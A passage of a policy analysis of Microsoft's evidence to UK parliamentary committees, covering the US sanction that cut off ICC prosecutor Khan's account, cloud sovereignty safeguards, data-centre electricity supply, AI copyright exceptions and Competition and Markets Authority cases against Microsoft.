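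Milward said the decision to cut Khan off was the court's, "not Microsoft's". He said Microsoft had worked with the court throughout and had never ended their agreement. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account, so Microsoft must have had to follow the sanction. "We did," Milward replied, and added that the court could switch its own users on and off. He compared this to Parliament, where the Parliamentary Digital Service decides whether an MP's email works.

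Microsoft later apologised to Parliament for an inaccuracy in what he had said about its dealings with the court, so his version calls for caution. Even if it were entirely accurate, it would not be very reassuring, because Khan lost his account as a result of an American sanction, whoever closed it. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the person named, which puts pressure on the employer to disconnect the employee. If the United States imposed sanctions on an MP, the Parliamentary Digital Service might face the same pressure.

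The case also has limits as a precedent. The sanction Milward described was against "a single individual", and the court kept its contract. It is evidence that Washington can reach one official through an American supplier, but not that it would cut off a whole government's services.

### What Microsoft's safeguards cover

Milward listed several protections that Microsoft offers or could offer. They deal with different risks.

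| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in Britain | Faults abroad and broken connections to other countries | An American company still runs them and must obey American law |
| Encryption added by the customer | Outsiders reading the data | The service can still stop, leaving the customer with data that are secret but hard to use |
| Azure Local, a version of the cloud that can run disconnected | A temporary interruption | A long one, and any work that the service cannot handle |
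| A promise to defend government customers in US courts | An order that the courts find unlawful | A lawful order, or a service that stops while the case continues |
| A new governance structure in the EU, which Britain could join | Poor outside scrutiny of Microsoft's decisions | It cannot release the parent company from American law |

Milward was candid about some of these limits. He said Azure Local worked only "over a period of time" and for certain workloads, and he offered the European structure to Britain as an option. He also said keeping data "on British shores" did not make them safer, because the security was the same everywhere. That is a fair point about hackers, but Byrne had asked about a foreign government stopping the service.

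The safeguards are much better at protecting secrets and getting customers through a short interruption than at resisting a lawful American order. It isn't clear that any of them would have saved Khan's account. A customer who wanted that protection would need a supplier outside American jurisdiction, or at least the means to move to one quickly, which would cost money and probably mean a narrower choice of services.

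The committee did not settle how far Britain should go in that direction. Byrne thought "a degree of sovereign capability" was part of the answer. Legh-Smith said that when he gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee before Christmas, he was unsure what it wanted sovereignty to mean for quantum technology. He said its chair had admitted that the members had several interpretations.

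### Microsoft's position later in 2026

Badanes repeated much of what Milward had said when she spoke to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February. She said Britain had made a "sensible start" and that Microsoft agreed with its distinction between models and uses. She thought the differences between countries' rules were the bigger problem, and said "Absolutely" when Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked whether she would welcome more harmonised standards.

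Badanes was better prepared for a question about extreme risks than Milward had been in 2023. Lord Rook, another Labour peer, asked what Microsoft was doing about the possibility of human extinction. She called it unlikely but extremely serious. She said Microsoft's framework for testing models covered chemical and biological risks, cyber operations, advanced autonomy and loss of human control, and that the company consulted outside experts. The framework followed voluntary commitments that companies had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, so Microsoft was still supervising itself.

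Smith was asking for more than that by the autumn. In July he had complained that American policy was "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. That is less reassuring than the "lighter touch" Milward had described five months earlier. In October Smith told the BBC that washing machines and cartons of milk had to meet more safety rules than AI did.

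Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reports that Smith wanted an emergency brake for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, both at the company running the model and in the cloud it runs on. He also wanted the law to require companies to tell victims when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into their systems. The most important measure, in his view, was for government evaluators to approve the most advanced models before release. He said voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

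Microsoft had already proposed both the brakes and the approval before release in 2023. Smith now argued for them more urgently and gave Britain a new role. He said the UK's AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models, and that the US government did not view the UK the way it viewed the EU. Milward had also praised the institute in February, but an institute that tests models by agreement is very different from one whose approval developers must have.

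### UK legislation since 2024

Britain still has no general AI law. The Labour government has said since 2024 that it intends to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had heard evidence from Badanes, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report called for a law and a new regulator, which Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, says should cover the entire AI supply chain.

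Ministers meanwhile proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever the companies were based, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The Bill also extends security rules to data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It would therefore affect Microsoft even without a separate AI law.

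The committee that questioned Milward, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a wider remit and is still chaired by Byrne. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, of safety evidence before release, and of compulsory incident reports. Brad Smith had requested something close to the last two a month earlier.

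On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which people would keep control of AI systems, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how developers managed risks. Ministers hope to reach it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), this will come before any dedicated British law.

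A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC another reason for holding back, saying that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). In February MPs had worried about losing access for a different reason, that Washington might withhold technology from Britain to get its way. Brad Smith's remarks suggest that Microsoft would not object to British officials approving models before release. But Microsoft depends on other companies for many of the models it sells, and its consent would not bind them.

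## The April 2026 hearing: electricity, copyright and competition

Milward returned to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 14 April 2026, for its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. He appeared with Matthew Evans, chief operating officer of techUK, and Clinton Hasell, chief business officer of Kao Data, a British company that builds and runs data centres. The panel talked mainly about what companies need to run AI in Britain, above all electricity and permission to copy data. Nobody on the panel represented artists, publishers or the other industries that want the same electricity, so the MPs had to raise those groups' objections themselves.

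### What Britain wants its data centres for

Sarah Edwards, chairing, asked whether Britain's AI infrastructure was good enough. Milward said it depended on what the country wanted to do, and distinguished three kinds of work. **Training** builds a model from huge amounts of data and can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. **Fine-tuning** adapts a trained model with further data, such as a bank's past correspondence, so that it answers letters in the bank's style. **Inference** runs the model to produce answers.

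Developers can train a model almost anywhere, and Milward doubted that Britain gained much from hosting training. Location matters more for inference, because distance slows the answers and some customers want their data kept in the country. He told the Business and Trade Committee that around 1,500 of Microsoft's 10,000 AI services ran physically in Britain. Two months earlier he had put the figure at 1,800, and he did not explain the difference.

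### Supply and price

All three witnesses complained about electricity. Evans concentrated on its price, citing estimates from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that electricity for a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about £220 million a year in Britain, £156 million in France, £67 million in Sweden and £55 million in the United States. Hasell said energy made up half of what customers paid to use Kao's data centres, compared with 15% in the US.

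Milward thought the supply of power was a tighter limit than its price, and gave two examples. Microsoft was planning capacity in the north of England that it could not switch on until 2033, so even if it finished building within 18 months, the site would stand idle for about five years. On another project, which he did not name, Microsoft had already spent perhaps £2.5 billion to £3 billion. That data centre was due to open at the end of 2026, but a substation upgrade was late, and the full supply would not arrive for another 18 months. Until then, Microsoft would have to be ready to turn off the entire data centre at 20 minutes' notice.

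He did not say how often he expected such an order. Even a small chance of one is a problem for a data centre that serves hospitals or banks, because its operator would need a second site ready to take over. Interruptions are less of a problem for training, since a developer can save its progress and resume later, but training is also the work most likely to move abroad because of high British electricity prices.

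The other witnesses' experience supports Milward's ranking. Hasell called access to grid power "probably the No. 1 constraint" for a developer, and said the local network had quoted 2037 for the next stage of Kao's site in Harlow. Evans said most operators waited between three and eight years, and that the connection date for one site near London had slipped by more than a decade. All three witnesses would benefit if ministers sped up connections for data centres, but the dates are specific enough for the network companies to dispute if they were wrong.

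Price still matters a lot for training, where a company can compare Britain with Sweden or Texas. Edwards mentioned that OpenAI had recently shelved its Stargate UK project, citing energy costs and regulation. Supply is the more serious limit for services that must be in Britain, because a company can pay a high price for electricity but cannot buy more than the network can deliver.

### Fitting ambitions to the power available

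Milward advised Britain to "right-size" its plans. Microsoft now builds 300-megawatt data centres and has a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre in the US. He said nobody could build one on that scale in Britain, whose data centres have a combined capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts. He thought this "could be just fine" if the country chose which work it needed to do at home. He also wanted investment in new power stations, including nuclear ones, and said Microsoft would really only buy green energy.

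This is reasonable advice for the next few years, since a promised data centre is of little use without a power supply. It is also easy for Microsoft to give, because the company can train models abroad and sell the results to British customers, whereas Kao Data's sites are all in Britain. Hasell feared that Britain would become an "AI taker" rather than an "AI maker" and lose control over services that its businesses depend on. Evans added that the current rush of AI investment might not last, so Britain should attract as much as it could now.

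Evans wanted the grid operators to remove speculative projects from the connection queue, a reform already under way. Charlie Maynard asked whether a data centre should then take priority over an equally ready project. Evans saw "a good case" for putting AI near the top, though he said the decision was largely for the government. Hasell suggested cheaper electricity in places such as Scotland, where the network sometimes pays wind farms to stop generating and consumers bear the cost. Cheaper power there could suit training particularly well, though Evans thought growing technology clusters in Edinburgh and Manchester would also create local demand for inference.

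Milward was more relaxed about chips. He acknowledged a global shortage, which he linked partly to events in the Middle East and the supply of helium, and praised the government for ordering some new designs in advance. But he thought making every component in Britain would be very expensive, and that existing international agreements met the country's needs. His account of the shortage suggests some caution about that, because trade agreements can't make up for a shortfall in the global supply of helium.

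### Microsoft's investments and Loughton

Microsoft's investment pledges to Britain have grown quickly. In November 2023 it said it would spend £2.5 billion over three years on data centres and related projects. Milward said one unnamed site had since absorbed at least that much. In September 2025 the company pledged £22 billion, the largest part of the American technology investments announced for President Trump's state visit, according to Hersey (2025) in *Microsoft CEO says economic growth from AI depends on companies' adoption*. Only about half of that sum was for building and equipping infrastructure, and the rest was for Microsoft's running costs in Britain.

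The 2025 plans included a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, in a data centre that the British company Nscale would build. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026. *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Daily Telegraph report that the network company could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. The site was due to open early in 2027 with 23,040 of Nvidia's advanced chips. A Microsoft spokesperson said the decision concerned "a single site" and that the partnership with Nscale continued.

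If the Telegraph's report is right, Loughton is good evidence for Milward's claim about supply, because the obstacle was the connection date rather than the cost of electricity. But the first phase needed only 50 megawatts, a twentieth of the gigawatt site he had told MPs was out of reach. His advice to aim smaller will not help much if the local network cannot connect even a project of that size.

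### Copyright law and the three kinds of AI work

Text and data mining (TDM) means analysing large amounts of text or data by computer. It raises copyright questions because the computer usually has to copy the material first, and in Britain that requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Since 2014, an exception has allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis in non-commercial research. A university scientist can rely on this exception to search thousands of journal articles for mentions of a gene, but a company cannot use it to train a commercial model.

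Joshua Reynolds, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested to the Business and Trade Committee's witnesses that looser copyright rules would put Britain in "a race to the bottom". Hasell answered that developers were training large language models in countries where the law and energy prices suited them. He said inference services "are not subject to those copyright laws", so Britain could still use the results. Milward took "a slightly different view", saying that limits on text and data mining also affected fine-tuning and inference because both need computers to read data.

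He was right about fine-tuning, which is further training and involves the same kind of copying. A law firm that fine-tunes a commercial service on a publisher's textbooks needs the publisher's permission, though it can use documents whose copyright it owns.

Whether inference raises copyright issues depends on what the service does. A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training need not copy any new works. If it searches the web and reads several articles before answering, it copies them, and a commercial service cannot rely on the research exception. Another exception allows some temporary copies made during a technical process, but it has strict conditions and may not cover everything such a service does. An answer that reproduces a substantial part of an article can also infringe copyright. Hasell's statement was therefore too broad, and Milward's is true of only some inference.

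*Getty Images v Stability AI*, the main British case, gives Hasell more support. Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped that part of the claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, so the High Court did not decide whether unlicensed commercial training in Britain is lawful. In November 2025 the court ruled that Stability had not brought an infringing copy into the country, because the finished model did not store copies of the photographs. On that reasoning, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without the model itself infringing copyright.

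Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. A ruling will leave some copyright questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates, including the claim about training that Getty abandoned. But if Getty wins, bringing a foreign-trained model into Britain could infringe copyright even when its answers contain no copied material, and Hasell's distinction would be much harder to rely on.

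### Microsoft's case for an exception

Milward gave the MPs only two sentences on copyright. Microsoft had made its full case four months earlier, in *Written evidence (AIC0012)* to a House of Lords committee. It asked for a new copyright exception that would let businesses analyse any work they can lawfully access, including public web pages, for commercial purposes without a licence. Copyright owners could still sue over outputs that copied their work.

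Microsoft gives the example of a retailer that wants to fine-tune a model on customers' product reviews, but a retailer can usually get permission through the terms its customers accept. Another example is a media company using its own archive, but the company needs no permission for articles it owns. Microsoft is more persuasive about software that detects images of child abuse, because developing it involves copying photographs that belong to other people, and it would be absurd to let the owners opt out.

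Microsoft also argued that licences could never cover enough material. It estimated that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was trained on the equivalent of 14.4 billion news articles, whereas the New York Times archive holds about 13 million. Nobody actively manages most websites, and the owners of many out-of-print books are hard to find. This makes licensing difficult, but it does not justify letting developers copy works without a licence when the owners are easy to find. Microsoft itself has bought access to material from the publisher Informa and others.

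Microsoft accepted in principle that authors should have a say over AI training. But it wanted opt-outs to rest on voluntary technical standards and apply only to the training of generative models, with no new legal enforcement mechanism. It also opposed making developers disclose their individual sources. It listed the EU among the examples Britain should follow, but it was asking for more freedom than developers have there, because EU law gives copyright owners a right to opt out of commercial text and data mining.

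### The Public First study

Microsoft also commissioned a study from Public First, a research and policy consultancy, which surveyed 1,000 businesses and modelled the effect of different copyright rules. *Why text and data mining matters for Britain's businesses* estimates that AI adoption would add £510 billion to the economy by 2035 in the best case, a full commercial exception, and £290 billion if businesses needed licences for all copyrighted content.

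The £510 billion is an estimate of what AI as a whole might add. Only £220 billion of it depends on copyright, and that is the difference between the two extremes. Public First estimated that rules like the EU's, which let copyright owners opt out, would reduce the best case by £60 billion, to £450 billion. On the study's figures, Britain could therefore get nearly three-quarters of the £220 billion under such rules.

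The survey found that 19% of businesses already use specialised TDM tools, and that 39% of those users said legal uncertainty was holding them back from further AI innovation. So there is some demand for clearer rules. But the researchers counted analysing customer records and transactions as TDM, and much of that raises no copyright problem, so the number of businesses that mine data is a poor guide to the number that need a new exception.

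### The creative industries and the government's retreat

Musicians, writers, publishers and film-makers, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, want developers to ask permission before copying their work and to pay for using it. They argue that a generative model can compete with the people whose work it was trained on. An opt-out would leave each artist to find out who was collecting their work and tell them to stop. It would also do little about copies that other people had posted elsewhere.

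Microsoft's evidence partly supports the last objection. The company described robots.txt, the file many publishers use to keep automated programs away from their pages, as "location-based" and not designed for choices about AI. A novelist who puts such a file on her own site can't add it to other sites that carry her work. Newer standards that attach the choice to the work itself may eventually solve this problem, but only if developers obey them.

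The weakest point in the creative industries' case is that British law has little power over AI training in other countries. If developers train abroad, a strict licensing rule may bring British artists no money and drive away some investment. Getty's abandoned claim shows that a copyright case can depend heavily on where the training happened.

The government asked for views between December 2024 and February 2025, when it preferred a commercial exception with an opt-out. More than 11,500 people and organisations replied. By the government's own count, 88% of online survey respondents wanted licences in all cases, and 3% backed its preferred option. These results showed ministers how little support they had among those most affected, though they do not measure public opinion, because a consultation attracts people with strong feelings.

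In March 2026 the government published a report on copyright and AI that Parliament had required by law. The government no longer preferred an opt-out, and it put off reform until it was more confident of the results. Evans told MPs a month later that techUK had been "quite comfortable" with an opt-out but that it was no longer an option. When the Labour MP Chris Bloore pressed him on what he wanted instead, he said that industry and the creative sector had to find a middle ground, and offered to send details. One possible middle ground, suggested by Microsoft's best examples, is an exception for analysis such as search and moderation that excludes training models whose products compete with the original works.

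### The Competition and Markets Authority's cases

Two weeks before the April hearing, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced its investigation into Microsoft's business software. The MPs did not ask Milward about it, and he did not bring it up. He does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the CMA's main cases involving Microsoft. The company has left that to Brad Smith and spokespeople.

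The most public dispute was over Activision, a video games publisher that Microsoft agreed to buy for $68.7 billion. In April 2023 the CMA blocked the purchase because it expected less innovation and choice in games streamed over the internet (*Microsoft Activision deal prevented to protect innovation and choice in cloud gaming*). Microsoft restructured the deal, transferring the streaming rights in most of the world to another publisher, Ubisoft, and the CMA approved it that October.

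The CMA looked into whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, and decided in March 2025 that it did not. It thought Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not taken control. Merger law therefore did not apply, and the CMA did not decide whether the partnership was good for competition.

The longest-running dispute is over cloud licensing. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that Microsoft was using its strength in business software to limit competition in the cloud. The group objected to the fees Microsoft charges when customers run products such as Windows Server on a rival's service (Sandle, 2026, *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation over cloud licensing*). Microsoft had already rejected the group's provisional findings, saying they wrongly singled out its licensing and ignored how AI was changing the market (Boyce, 2025, *Microsoft,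 Amazon fire back at UK antitrust regulator's cloud concerns*).

*UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Microsoft and Amazon in March 2026. Its inquiry group had advised it to pursue binding designations for cloud services instead. The commitments covered the fees for moving data out of a cloud and how well different companies' services work together. The CMA left Microsoft's licensing to the new investigation.

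On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for how the company behaves in particular markets. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office software, security software and databases. The CMA also plans to examine whether rival AI providers can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot, according to *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026). This is directly relevant to Milward's description of Microsoft in April as mainly an "orchestration layer" that connects customers to AI models. If a company's staff already work in Word and Excel, Microsoft has an advantage in deciding which AI they see first.

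Microsoft opposes the designation. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), Microsoft argues that customers choose its products for their value, that the proposal is too broad, and that commercial success does not prove entrenched power. Google, a rival with its own interest in the result, supports the CMA. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. A designation alone would not change Microsoft's conduct, since the CMA would still have to impose specific requirements.

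### The 2023 warning about business

In February 2023, Milward warned MPs that investors saw Britain as a tough place for regulation. Two weeks earlier, the CMA had published its provisional findings against Microsoft's Activision deal. Milward did not mention the deal, and there is no evidence that he had it in mind. But Microsoft had a very large purchase at stake, and hearing that from him would have been useful to the committee.

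Smith made the connection openly after the CMA blocked the deal. IT Pro's *Tough and fair* quotes him as saying that confidence in the UK had been "severely shaken" and that the EU was a "more attractive place to start a business". Two months earlier, Milward had called the EU a model of how not to regulate AI. The two men were talking about different kinds of regulation, so they did not contradict each other, but Microsoft's view of which place was friendlier to business evidently depended on which decision it was responding to. Smith called the CMA "tough and fair" after it approved the restructured deal.

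Microsoft's investments give little support to the idea that the CMA drove it away. The 2023 pledge came a month after the Activision approval, so it does not show what the company would have done if the block had stood. The 2025 pledge is better evidence, because Microsoft made it less than two months after the inquiry group had found against its cloud licensing. Smaller investors may react differently, and Milward's warning was about investors in general. But unlike most regulation, competition cases are often wanted by other businesses. A rule that made Microsoft's software cheaper to run on rival clouds would cost Microsoft money but save some of its British customers money.
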